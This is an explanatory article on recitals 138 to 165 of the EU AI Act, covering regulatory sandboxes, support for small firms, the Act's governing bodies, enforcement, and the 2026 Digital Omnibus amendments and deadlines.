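# Recitals 138 to 165 of the EU AI Act: sandboxes, small firms, governing bodies and enforcement

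## What are these recitals, and which bodies do they describe?

Recitals 138 to 165 are 28 paragraphs in the preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The lawmakers use them to give their reasons for the parts of the Act on supervised testing of new AI systems, help for small firms, the bodies that administer the Act, and checks on systems already on the market.

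The law professor Nathalie Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the Act product safety legislation at heart, with stricter rules for riskier systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of the Act's four risk levels. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, such as social scoring. The second level is high-risk systems. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as sorting job applications or scoring exams (listed in Annex III). Others are high-risk because they are a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one (Annex I). Systems at the third level, such as chatbots, have only transparency duties, and the Act adds no new requirements for the rest. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which developers can build into many systems.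 Large language models are the usual example.

Most duties fall on the provider. This is the firm or public body that develops a system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Some duties fall on the deployer, who uses a system in the course of work.

### The legal weight of a recital

EU regulations open with recitals, which give reasons for the rules in the articles that follow. The verb usually marks the difference. Under recital 154, national authorities "should" use their powers independently, and Article 70(1) makes this a duty by using "shall".

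The EU Court of Justice uses recitals to interpret articles, but within limits. In *Nilsson* (C-162/97, 1998), the Court held that a preamble has no binding legal force and that nobody can rely on it to depart from the act's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (C-136/04, 2005), it added that a recital cannot support a reading clearly contrary to an article's wording. Recitals are still important within those limits. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, notes that authorities and courts read the articles in light of them.

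Recitals can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot change them. Article 67 lists "civil society" among the groups that should have places on an advisory forum, but does not define the term. In recital 150, the lawmakers count the social partners (trade unions and employers' associations) as part of civil society, which gives a union a good argument that it qualifies. Recital 149 is less useful to the union. The lawmakers want the European Artificial Intelligence Board to "reflect the various interests of the AI eco-system", but Article 65 reserves the Board's seats for the member states, one each, and the recital cannot add more.

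### A map of recitals 138 to 165

The table pairs each recital with the articles that carry it out, and shows which of those articles the lawmakers changed in July 2026. The numbering is that of the text the Parliament and the Council adopted. (The reprint that accompanies Smuha's introduction runs fifteen numbers lower, so anyone who looks up recital 138 there will find the paragraph on national authorities.)

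| Recitals | Subject | Matching articles | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138–139 | Regulatory sandboxes | 57, 58 | Both |
| 140 | Personal data in sandboxes | 59 | No |
| 141 | Real-world testing outside sandboxes | 60, 61, 76 | 60 and 76; new Article 60a |
| 142 | AI for social and environmental ends | None of its own | – |
| 143 | Support for small firms | 62 | No |
| 144, 145, 147 | EU funding, innovation hubs, testing facilities | None of their own; 58 mentions hubs and facilities | – |
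| 146 | Simpler quality management | 63 | Yes |
| 148 | Governance in general, AI Office | 64 | Yes |
| 149 | AI Board | 65, 66 | No |
| 150 | Advisory forum | 67 | No |
| 151 | Scientific panel | 68, 69 | 69 only |
| 152 | Union AI testing support | 84 | No |
| 153–154 | National authorities | 70 | Yes, on guidance to firms |
| 155 | Monitoring after sale, serious incidents | 72, 73 | 72 only |
| 156, 158–160 | Market surveillance, including finance and biometrics | 74 | No |
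| 157 | Fundamental rights bodies, systems that present a risk | 77, 79–82 | 77 only |
| 161 | Systems built on general-purpose models | 75 | Yes; new Articles 75a–75d |
| 162–164 | Enforcement against model providers | 88–94 | No |
| 165 | Voluntary codes of conduct | 95 | Yes |

Some recitals have no corresponding article. Recital 142, for instance, encourages member states to fund AI that helps people with disabilities or helps meet environmental targets, but the Act does not require them to do so.

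### The 2026 amendments and the current dates

The changes in the last column come from Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the Official Journal, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The two presidents signed the text on 8 July, the Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before most of the Act was due to apply. (A research briefing, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its author last updated in October 2026, puts the adoption at 29 May. The Journal's dates are the ones to use.)

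The Omnibus makes 43 numbered changes to the Act but leaves its recitals untouched. It has 47 recitals of its own, so the Act now has two preambles, and the older one is out of date in places. Recital 146 still limits simpler quality management to microenterprises, while Article 63 now allows it for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) generally; recital 28 of the Omnibus explains the change. Recital 161 gives the AI Office supervision of a system when one provider supplies both the system and its underlying model. Article 75 now extends this to providers within the same corporate group and to AI in very large online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. Where an old recital conflicts with a new article, the article prevails under *Nilsson*.

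The best-known change is a delay. In recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus, the lawmakers explain that the technical standards and the national authorities were late. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, when the rest were still in preparation.

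The dates of application are now as follows:

- 2 February 2025: the general provisions and the original eight prohibitions.
- 2 August 2025: the rules on general-purpose AI models, on the governing bodies, on the organisations that certify high-risk systems, and on most penalties.
- 2 August 2026: the general date, from which most of the remaining rules apply and enforcement begins.
- 2 December 2026: a ninth prohibition, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Providers of generative systems that were on the market before August must also mark their output as artificial from this date.
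- 2 August 2027: the deadline for every member state to have a regulatory sandbox (a framework for developing and testing AI under an authority's supervision) in operation.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems under Annex III, sixteen months later than first planned.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems under Annex I, a year later than first planned.

The governance chapter, Articles 64 to 70, has therefore applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk rules that will make up much of the work. These articles give the bodies in recitals 148 to 154 their legal form.

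### The AI Office

The Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, some months before the Act became law. Under recital 148, the Office's mission is to build up expertise on AI at EU level and help carry out EU law on AI. It is part of the Commission, so it has no members or governing board. Under the definition in Article 3(47), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 148* reproduces, the Act's references to the AI Office mean the Commission.

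Article 64 requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise through the Office, and member states to make the Office's tasks easier. The Omnibus added a third paragraph requiring that the Office have adequate resources to enforce the Act, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so its funding still depends on the annual budget. The Office's tasks are set out elsewhere in the Act. It runs the Board's secretariat, provides templates and an information platform, coordinates joint investigations by national authorities, and supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems. It is the only EU-level body in this chapter that can make binding decisions on companies, and it can fine them.

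Yet nothing in Articles 64 to 70 guarantees the AI Office's independence. In its negotiating position of June 2023, the Parliament proposed making the Office an independent EU body with its own legal personality. The final text instead keeps enforcement in the Commission, which also has the job of promoting AI in Europe. An official who finds a serious fault in a European company's flagship model therefore works for an institution that also wants the company to succeed. The Commission's overview presents the Act as part of a package, alongside an action plan and a network of "AI Factories", meant to strengthen uptake and investment.

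The EU Treaty (Article 17) requires the Commission to be completely independent and forbids its members to take instructions from any government. The Court of Justice can review all the Commission's decisions under the Act, and recital 169 gives it unlimited jurisdiction over penalties. These safeguards mostly protect companies from bad decisions and the Commission from pressure by national governments. They do much less when the Commission decides not to act against a company. The Omnibus helps a little. When a national authority asks the Office to look into a system under the Office's supervision, the Office must now say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

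### The AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together representatives of the 27 member states. Under Article 65, each state names one representative for a three-year term, renewable once. Recital 149 allows states to choose anyone from a public body who has the competences and powers to coordinate matters nationally. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, takes part as an observer, and the AI Office attends without a vote.

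One of the national representatives takes the chair. The AI Office provides the secretariat, convenes meetings when the chair asks, and prepares the agenda. The members adopt their own rules of procedure by a two-thirds majority. They must also set up two standing sub-groups, one where market surveillance authorities can exchange experience and one for notifying authorities. (Market surveillance authorities check systems on the market; notifying authorities approve and monitor the private or public bodies that certify systems before sale.)

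Article 66 lists the Board's tasks under fifteen headings, and nearly all of them consist of advising, coordinating and sharing information. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations on almost anything to do with the Act, at the Commission's request or on its own initiative. For example, it can advise on possible additions to the list of high-risk uses, technical standards, or alerts about dangerous general-purpose models.

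The Board's advice is not binding, but the Commission must take "utmost account" of its opinion when assessing codes of practice for general-purpose models and for the labelling of AI-generated content, and when writing guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale. The AI Office must also provide standard templates for the areas that the Board specifies. The Omnibus gave the Board the further task of adopting recommendations on AI literacy. The Board's most consequential act so far was to join the Commission in August 2025 in finding that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to the rules for these models, was adequate.

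Article 65(7) requires the Board to be organised in a way that safeguards its objectivity and impartiality. However, its members still represent their governments, and the Act does not prevent a government from telling its representative how to vote.

### The advisory forum

The advisory forum's purpose under recital 150 is to involve stakeholders and to give technical expertise to the Board and the Commission. The Commission appoints the members from among stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, for two years, which can be extended by up to four more. Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The Act does not set a total number of members.

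Article 67 requires the advisory forum's membership to balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, SMEs and larger firms. The forum elects two co-chairs, meets at least twice a year and publishes an annual report.

Industry may still carry more weight than this suggests. Three of the five permanent seats belong to organisations that write technical standards, and only one belongs to a body with a general mandate for people's rights. Companies supply many of the experts who sit on standards committees. The lawmakers seem to have known that others find it harder to take part, because in recital 143 they ask member states to help SMEs and "other relevant stakeholders" join in standard-setting. It is also unclear from Article 67 whether standards organisations count as commercial or non-commercial members, which could shift the balance by three seats.

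It makes sense to include these standards organisations in the forum, because without them its members would know less about the main means of complying with the Act. A high-risk system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, so the people who write the standards have a large part in deciding what the Act means in practice.

The forum's composition may matter less than its limited role. Its opinions do not bind the Board or the Commission, and under Article 67(8) it prepares them at the request of one or the other, whereas the Board can also act on its own initiative. Apart from the annual report, Article 67 gives the forum no clear way to raise a problem formally. Its representatives may be invited to attend the Board's sub-groups as observers "where appropriate".

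### The scientific panel and the testing support structures

The scientific panel consists of individual experts whom the Commission selects for their up-to-date scientific or technical knowledge of AI. The Commission consults the Board on the number of experts and must ensure fair gender and geographical representation. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 of March 2025 sets out the rules for the panel and allows up to 60 experts. The Commission invited applications in June 2025.

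The scientific panel's main job is to support the AI Office on general-purpose AI. Under Article 68, the experts help develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating models, advise on which models pose a systemic risk, and can alert the Office to dangers. They can also help national authorities on request, though member states may have to pay for this. The original Article 69 left the level of fees to the implementing act, but since the Omnibus, the rate is the same one the Commission pays.

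The panel's advice does not bind the Office either, though an alert can lead to an investigation. Once appointed, the panel's experts have stronger protection for their independence, on paper, than anyone else in the chapter. Each must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, must publish a declaration of interests, and must "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", including the Commission. However, the panel is not wholly outside the institution it advises, because the Commission chooses the experts and the AI Office manages their conflicts of interest.

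Recital 152 adds Union AI testing support structures, which are technical facilities and so have no members. Under Article 84, the Commission designates one or more of them to test AI systems for the authorities, develop new methods of analysis, and give independent technical or scientific advice when the Board, the Commission or a market surveillance authority asks for it. Test results are not binding, but an authority may need them as evidence for a binding decision. The structures are meant to spare smaller countries the cost of building their own laboratories. Article 69 requires the Commission to organise this testing support and the panel's advice so that they work together efficiently.

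### The national authorities

Member states enforce the Act outside the areas that belong to the AI Office. Article 70 requires each member state to establish or designate at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, together called the "national competent authorities". One of the market surveillance authorities must act as the single point of contact for the public, other member states and the EU. The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the competent authority for the EU's own institutions.

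Recital 153 allows governments to appoint "any kind of public entity" as an authority, and they can give all the tasks to one body or divide them among several. The authorities' decisions are binding. For example, a market surveillance authority can order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. Authorities may also give guidance, particularly to smaller firms. Many governments were late in naming their authorities, which is one reason for the delay to the high-risk rules.

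The Act is more demanding about the authorities' resources, requiring enough permanent staff with a thorough understanding of AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety risks. Every two years, starting in August 2025, each government has to report to the Commission on the authorities' money and staff and assess whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the Board, which can make recommendations but cannot make a government spend more.

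Article 70 requires the authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias", and their members must avoid anything incompatible with their duties. This is a weaker standard than the "complete independence" that recital 159 calls for when authorities supervise biometric systems in policing, migration and justice. EU data protection law also uses the phrase "complete independence", which the Court of Justice interpreted in *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07, 2010) as ruling out even ordinary state supervision of a data protection authority. For other kinds of AI system, a government may choose a department of one of its own ministries as the authority, as long as the department works impartially.

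## How do regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing work?

Under recital 138, each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox, where providers can develop and test new AI systems "under strict regulatory oversight" by national authorities before the systems go on sale. A sandbox can be physical, digital or a mixture of both. Under recital 139, sandboxes are meant to help companies learn how the law applies to their products, and to help authorities learn about the technology and its risks. They are also meant to bring new systems to market sooner, especially those of small firms.

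Regulatory sandboxes first emerged in British fintech regulation in 2016, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliament research note by Marcelin. Some sandboxes suspend legal requirements during a test. The AI Act gives authorities no general power to do this, so participants mainly get advice, supervision and some protection from fines.

### A hiring tool in the sandbox

A hypothetical start-up in Lisbon has written a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. This is a high-risk use under Annex III, so from December 2027 the program will have to meet the Act's requirements, including those on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The start-up is unsure how some of these apply to its program. For instance, it doesn't know how much testing for bias is enough when very few women applied for the jobs in its training data.

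It decides to apply to a sandbox. Article 58 leaves much of the procedure to an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that the Commission adopts. So far there is only a draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), so some of the following steps could change. Under the draft, a provider can apply if its system is not yet on the market or is about to undergo a substantial modification. The authority considers whether the applicant faces a real regulatory difficulty and how much others could learn from the case. It also looks at the public benefit, the novelty of the system, and the proposal's "maturity and economic viability". It must answer within three months, and the applicant can appeal. (Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing.)

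If the authority accepts the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan that sets out the objectives, the timetable and the legal requirements they will examine. If the risks require it, the plan also includes safeguards and a procedure for serious incidents. If the start-up wants to try the program on real applicants, the plan for that test goes into the same document. The start-up should also mark anything confidential at this stage because, under the draft, the rest is presumed open to disclosure by the authority.

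During the project, the authority explains what the Act requires and supervises the tests. The data protection authority must also be involved, because CVs are personal data. Suppose the tests show that the program gives low ranks to people with career gaps, most of whom are women. The start-up must then reduce the risk, perhaps by retraining the program. If it cannot do so effectively, *Article 57* allows the authority to suspend the testing or the start-up's participation, temporarily or permanently, and requires it to tell the AI Office. The draft also allows a suspension when a participant breaches the plan or asks to stop.

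At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. Under the draft, it has two months to do this. On request, it also provides written proof of what the start-up successfully completed. The start-up can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that certify systems) must take them "positively into account", to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent".

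A start-up with a hiring tool gains less from the report than the maker of a medical device, who often needs a notified body. Under Article 43, the provider of a hiring tool carries out the assessment itself, so the start-up has no outside certifier to persuade. The report would be more useful later, if a market surveillance authority had doubts about the tool.

### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participant for infringing the AI Act as long as it observes the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The participant is also safe from fines under another law if the authority responsible for that law actively helped to supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance.

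This second protection may be more valuable to the start-up. Article 2(8) already exempts testing from the Act before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies as soon as the start-up processes its first CV, and GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

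Participants can still be sued for damages under the ordinary liability rules, for example by an applicant harmed by a faulty test. The authority can still order corrections. The draft also makes participants responsible for complying with any EU law that nobody supervises in the sandbox.

The sentence about damages covers "providers and prospective providers", while the sentence about fines under the Act mentions only prospective providers. This is probably a drafting error, but a company that brings an existing product into a sandbox for a major revision would be wise to ask the authority about it first.

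### Reusing personal data

The start-up would like to train its program on old CVs that a recruitment agency collected to fill other jobs. Data protection law restricts this kind of reuse. Recital 140 and Article 59 create an exception within sandboxes, but only for systems that safeguard a substantial public interest in one of these areas:

- public safety and public health;
- environmental protection and climate measures;
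- sustainable energy;
- the safety of transport, critical infrastructure and networks;
- the quality and efficiency of public administration and services.

A program that detects tumours in hospital scans could qualify, but a commercial hiring tool does not. The program's developer would still have to meet every condition on a long list. The developer must need the data to meet the high-risk requirements, and anonymised or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose. The developer must also keep the data in a separate, protected environment and delete them when the project or the retention period ends. Personal data created in the sandbox must stay there, and the processing must not lead to decisions that affect the people concerned.

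The start-up therefore needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using the CVs, just as it would outside a sandbox. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) was worried that participants might overlook this, and in March 2026 invited the Commission to state it explicitly in the implementing act. However, the Omnibus's new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

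### Testing outside a sandbox

A provider can also test a high-risk system on real people without joining a sandbox. Recital 141 gives faster development as the reason, but calls for safeguards because of the possible consequences for individuals.

Under Article 60, the start-up would have to send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority in the country where the test will take place. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The start-up must also register the test in an EU database. The test can last up to six months, and the start-up can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

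Each applicant in the test must give informed consent. Article 61 requires the start-up to explain the purpose and length of the test, the right to refuse or withdraw without disadvantage, and how to have the program's output reversed or disregarded. This consent is separate from any consent to the processing of personal data. Police forces can run a test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the test must not negatively affect the participants, and the police must delete the participants' data afterwards.

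Consent is awkward in hiring because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. The Act also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's output, which is difficult once an employer has rejected someone and filled the post. In the safest design, recruiters would choose as usual, without seeing the program's ranking, and the start-up would compare their choices with the ranking afterwards. The start-up would then learn less about how recruiters behave when they can see the ranking, which it also needs to know.

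Market surveillance authorities can inspect a test without warning. After a serious incident or a breach of the conditions, Article 76 allows them to order changes, suspend the test or end it. The provider is liable for any damage, as in a sandbox, but Article 60 does not include the sandbox protection from fines.

The original Article 60 covered only the high-risk uses in Annex III. The Omnibus extended it to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Section B contains products such as cars, aircraft and trains, which have their own safety laws, and the Act mostly does not apply to them directly. The new Article 60a lets each member state decide whether to permit testing for Section B products. A state that permits testing must adopt a framework for it and notify the Commission before the framework takes effect. The provider and the authority must also agree on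 a testing plan, and the authority's failure to respond does not count as agreement.

Article 60a carries over most of the conditions in Article 60, including consent and the time limit. It omits the requirement that people can reverse the system's output, presumably because nobody can undo an emergency stop by a car. States must still ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but they must decide for themselves what should replace reversibility.

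### The unfinished implementing act

The Commission published its draft rules for sandboxes in December 2025 and, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, took comments until 13 January 2026. A committee of member state representatives must consider the text before the Commission can adopt it. The Commission had not adopted it when Marcelin wrote in the spring, and appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

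The draft needs more work in any case. It still gives the old deadline of August 2026 for national sandboxes. The Omnibus has also since amended *Article 58* so that the rules must cover the governance of sandboxes, including the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries.

The EDPS raised several objections to the draft:

- **Selection.** Authorities may find it "complex or even impossible" to judge a proposal's economic viability, and the Act does not mention this criterion. If the Commission keeps it, the EDPS wants clear and objective measures.
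- **Personal data.** The sandbox plan should state which categories of data the participant may process, and with what safeguards.
- **Cooperation.** An authority can suspend a project because of a risk to fundamental rights, but there is no explicit guidance on consulting the bodies that specialise in those rights.
- **Publication.** The draft makes publication of an exit report depend on the participant's agreement, then allows the authority to publish key findings from it. The EDPS asked whether the second rule applies only when the participant has refused.

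The objection to the economic viability criterion is strong. AI regulators have no particular skill in judging business plans, and an understaffed authority might use the criterion to favour well-funded companies. There is some case for checking that a project is serious, since places are limited, but the separate test of "maturity" could do that.

### How many sandboxes are there?

In August 2025, Spain was the only member state with an AI sandbox in operation, according to a count that Marcelin attributes to Ahern (2025), a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin. Five others were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and 16 had not disclosed their plans. These figures add up to 26, so one of the 27 member states is missing. The count is more than a year old, and other sandboxes may well have opened since.

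Governments now have until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than the original Act allowed. They can also share a sandbox or join an existing one, if it gives their own companies equivalent coverage. The Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises.

Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Its main published result is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act, which the Spanish authority AESIA drew from this early experience and issued that December. The guidelines are useful because companies outside the sandbox can read them too. However, the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so the pilot cannot show whether a sandbox makes it quicker or cheaper to comply with them.

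### Evidence from finance

The best evidence that sandboxes help companies comes from the one that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, studied how much money the sandbox's participants raised. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the study could compare firms that had entered with firms that had not. After entry, firms raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

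Because firms entered at different times, this is better than a simple before-and-after comparison. But the FCA accepted only 50 of the 146 applicants in its first two rounds, and it may have chosen firms that were about to do well anyway. Comparing earlier groups with later ones only partly solves this problem.

Only some of this is likely to carry over to AI. The economists attribute the benefits to lower regulatory costs and better information for investors about the firms. An AI start-up could benefit from the second effect, since a regulator's close look at its product may reassure investors. The cost savings would probably be smaller. A financial firm generally needs a licence before it can trade, and the FCA's sandbox offered a limited one for the test, but most AI developers need no licence. The study also measured benefits to firms, not whether sandboxes make products safer for the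 public.

### The main objections

Critics worry first about money and staff. Ahern sees considerable challenges for member states in building the capacity to run sandboxes, and Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that extra administration and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits. Article 57 requires states to give their authorities sufficient resources but sets no minimum. Joint sandboxes are a better answer for small countries because several governments could share a few specialists, although a company may then have to deal with an authority that works in another language and is less familiar with the company's national law.

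Ahern and Marcelin both warn that if some sandboxes are stricter than others, companies may also pick the most lenient. The draft rules do not confine applicants to their home country, so the Lisbon start-up could apply in Madrid. Article 58 also requires countries to recognise participation in each other's sandboxes, which makes a lenient one more attractive. Common selection criteria and templates from the AI Board should narrow the differences between countries, but they cannot determine how hard an official presses a company about a weak test result.

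Companies also complain that they could spend months in a sandbox and leave without any presumption that their system complies. They would get that presumption by following harmonised standards, but most of these are still missing. The Commission's draft states that neither taking part in a sandbox nor leaving one counts as approval to sell the system.

This rule is also the best protection against lenient sandboxes. If an exit report guaranteed conformity throughout the EU, the least demanding authority could set the standard for everyone. Under the rule, a market surveillance authority can still find fault with a system that received a generous report in another country. The rule seems worth keeping, even though it makes sandboxes less attractive to companies. Until the remaining standards appear, an authority's guidance on what the requirements mean is still useful.

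### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026, the Council announced that the member states had agreed on common principles for regulatory sandboxes in general, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The Commission had proposed the principles in September, in the form of a recommendation. Its press release, reproduced in Europalov's *Rekommandasjon om felles regler for å støtte europeisk innovasjon* (2026), described the recommendation as a framework for areas that EU legislation does not yet cover. The recommendation therefore does not replace the AI Act's rules on sandboxes.

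The recommendation is not binding. It encourages governments to set clear conditions on matters such as eligibility, liability and confidential information, and to make cross-border sandboxes easier. It goes further than the AI Act by describing sandboxes that can include temporary exemptions from legal requirements. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) interprets the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

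For AI, the guidance on collecting and analysing the results of experiments may be the most useful part. The AI Act already requires authorities to report every year on their sandboxes, including incidents and lessons learned. If they also recorded how long compliance took and how much it cost, both for companies in the sandbox and for similar companies outside it, they could judge whether sandboxes are worth the money.

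## What do small firms get?

The EU AI Act makes several concessions to small firms, including free places in sandboxes. Recitals 142 to 147 of the original Act give the reasons. The concern is that small firms lack the lawyers and training to understand the rules, and recital 146 calls a quality management system "one of the most costly obligations".

The concessions differ in legal strength. A firm can claim some for itself, such as a simpler form for its technical documentation. Others, such as training, are duties of governments, and no firm has a right to a particular course. The lawmakers encourage funding for socially useful AI but do not require it.

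### Which firms qualify

The original Act referred to SMEs without defining them. The Omnibus added a definition and a second category, the small mid-cap enterprise (SMC). Both definitions refer to European Commission recommendations. The thresholds below come from the Commission's *SME definition* page and its *Definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025).

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance sheet total |
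|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| SMC | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To count as an SME, a firm must meet the staff limit and either of the financial limits. It must also count the staff and money of companies that control it or hold a large stake in it, so a 20-person subsidiary of a big software group does not qualify.

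According to European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)*, the Council and Parliament provisionally agreed in June 2026, in a separate package, to raise the SMC thresholds to 1,000 staff and €200 million in turnover. The AI Act refers to the 2025 recommendation, so the higher limits would not apply to it automatically.

The SMC category covers few firms, but most of the large ones. EUbusiness gives a total of 25.85 million companies in Europe, of which about 43,000 are too big to be SMEs. Around 38,000 of those now count as SMCs, which leaves only some 5,400 companies outside both groups. (These are companies of every kind, and most will never develop a high-risk AI system.)

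### What a firm can claim

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows which benefits lawmakers extended to SMCs and which they kept for SMEs.

| Benefit | SMEs | SMCs | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free access to national sandboxes | Yes, apart from exceptional costs | No | 58 |
| Priority access to national sandboxes | Yes, with an office or branch in the EU | No | 62 |
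| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the AI Office opens one | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| Simplified technical documentation | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 | 11 |
| Simplified quality management | Yes, if independent of other firms | No | 63 |
| Reduced fees for outside assessment | Yes | No | 62 |
| Lower fine ceiling for breaches of provider duties | Yes | Yes, since July 2026 | 99 |
| Lower fine ceiling for prohibited practices | Yes | No | 99 |

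The technical documentation is the file in which a provider explains how a high-risk system works and how it meets the requirements. Under Article 11, the Commission must produce a simplified form for this file, and notified bodies must accept the form. The form was originally meant for small firms and microenterprises, but it must now also suit companies with up to 749 staff, which could make it longer.

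A quality management system is the set of written procedures a provider uses to stay compliant, for example when it tests a system, manages data or reports an incident. Article 63 is no longer limited to microenterprises, so any SME can now simplify its quality management system, provided it has no "partner" or "linked" enterprises. Broadly, a partner owns at least 25% of the firm, or the firm owns that much of the partner, while linked firms are under common control. If a company with 20 staff owns another with ten, it is still an SME when the staff of both are counted, but neither company can use Article 63. Start-ups with outside investors are somewhat less likely to be excluded, because a venture capital fund's stake of up to 50% generally doesn't count under the SME definition.

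The value of this benefit depends on guidelines the Commission must write on which elements a firm can simplify. Firms that do not qualify can still rely on Article 17, which makes quality management proportionate to the provider's size. The Omnibus added a mention of SMEs and SMCs to that article, but the rule already applied to providers of every size.

Reduced assessment fees matter only to a firm that needs a notified body. The European Commission's *Article 62* page bases the reduction on the firm's size, the size of its market and "other relevant indicators". A small maker of medical devices could save money this way, but the Lisbon start-up with the hiring tool would not, because it assesses its own system. Many notified bodies are private companies, and some may prefer larger clients who pay the full price.

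### How large can a fine be?

Article 99 sets the maximum fines, each as a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The figures are €35 million and 7% for a prohibited practice, and €15 million and 3% for a breach of a provider's duties. For a large company, the maximum is whichever is higher.

Fines for SMEs are capped at the lower figure, whatever the breach. The amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* includes a new paragraph 6a, which gives SMCs the same treatment only for breaches of duties and for giving false information to authorities. Paragraph 6a does not mention prohibited practices.

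The following table applies these rules to three firms. The second is assumed to have too many staff to be an SME.

| Firm | Breach of provider duties | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| SME, turnover €20 million | €0.6 million | €1.4 million |
| SMC, turnover €80 million | €2.4 million | €35 million |
| Large firm, turnover €1 billion | €30 million | €70 million |

Before the Omnibus, the second firm could have been fined €15 million for breaching a provider's duties. Its maximum fine for a prohibited practice is unchanged and amounts to 44% of its turnover.

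An SME with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice, but if it grows slightly and becomes an SMC, the maximum rises to €35 million. In recital 6 of the Omnibus, the lawmakers say they want firms to move smoothly from one category to the next, but they presumably thought the prohibited practices too serious to extend the lower limit to SMCs.

These are ceilings, and actual fines may be much lower. Authorities must consider the harm, the firm's size and whether it acted on purpose, among other things. The lower ceilings apply only to AI systems. Article 101, on fines for providers of general-purpose models, sets no lower ceiling for small firms.

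### What governments should offer

Under Article 62, member states must organise training on the Act for small firms, answer their questions and help them take part in writing technical standards. The AI Office must run publicity campaigns as well as provide its templates and information platform. The article sets no minimum for any of this, so a government could probably comply by holding a few seminars and answering questions by email.

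Recital 143 contains two ideas that are not in Article 62. It suggests that governments accept documents in a language that many deployers in other countries understand, because translation can be expensive for a small provider. It also says the Commission should regularly assess small firms' compliance costs.

Recital 142 encourages governments to fund socially useful projects, in which developers should work with experts on subjects such as inequality, accessibility and the environment. Recital 144 adds that EU programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research, should contribute to the Act's aims "as appropriate", though firms still have to win grants in the usual way.

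Recital 145 names three existing services that can give technical help to providers and notified bodies:

- **The AI-on-demand platform** is an online collection of data sets, models and tools, mostly from European research projects.
- **European Digital Innovation Hubs** are regional centres where firms can get training, try out a technology before they buy it, and find investors.
- **Testing and experimentation facilities** let developers test nearly finished products in realistic settings. There are four networks of them, for manufacturing, healthcare, farming and food, and cities.

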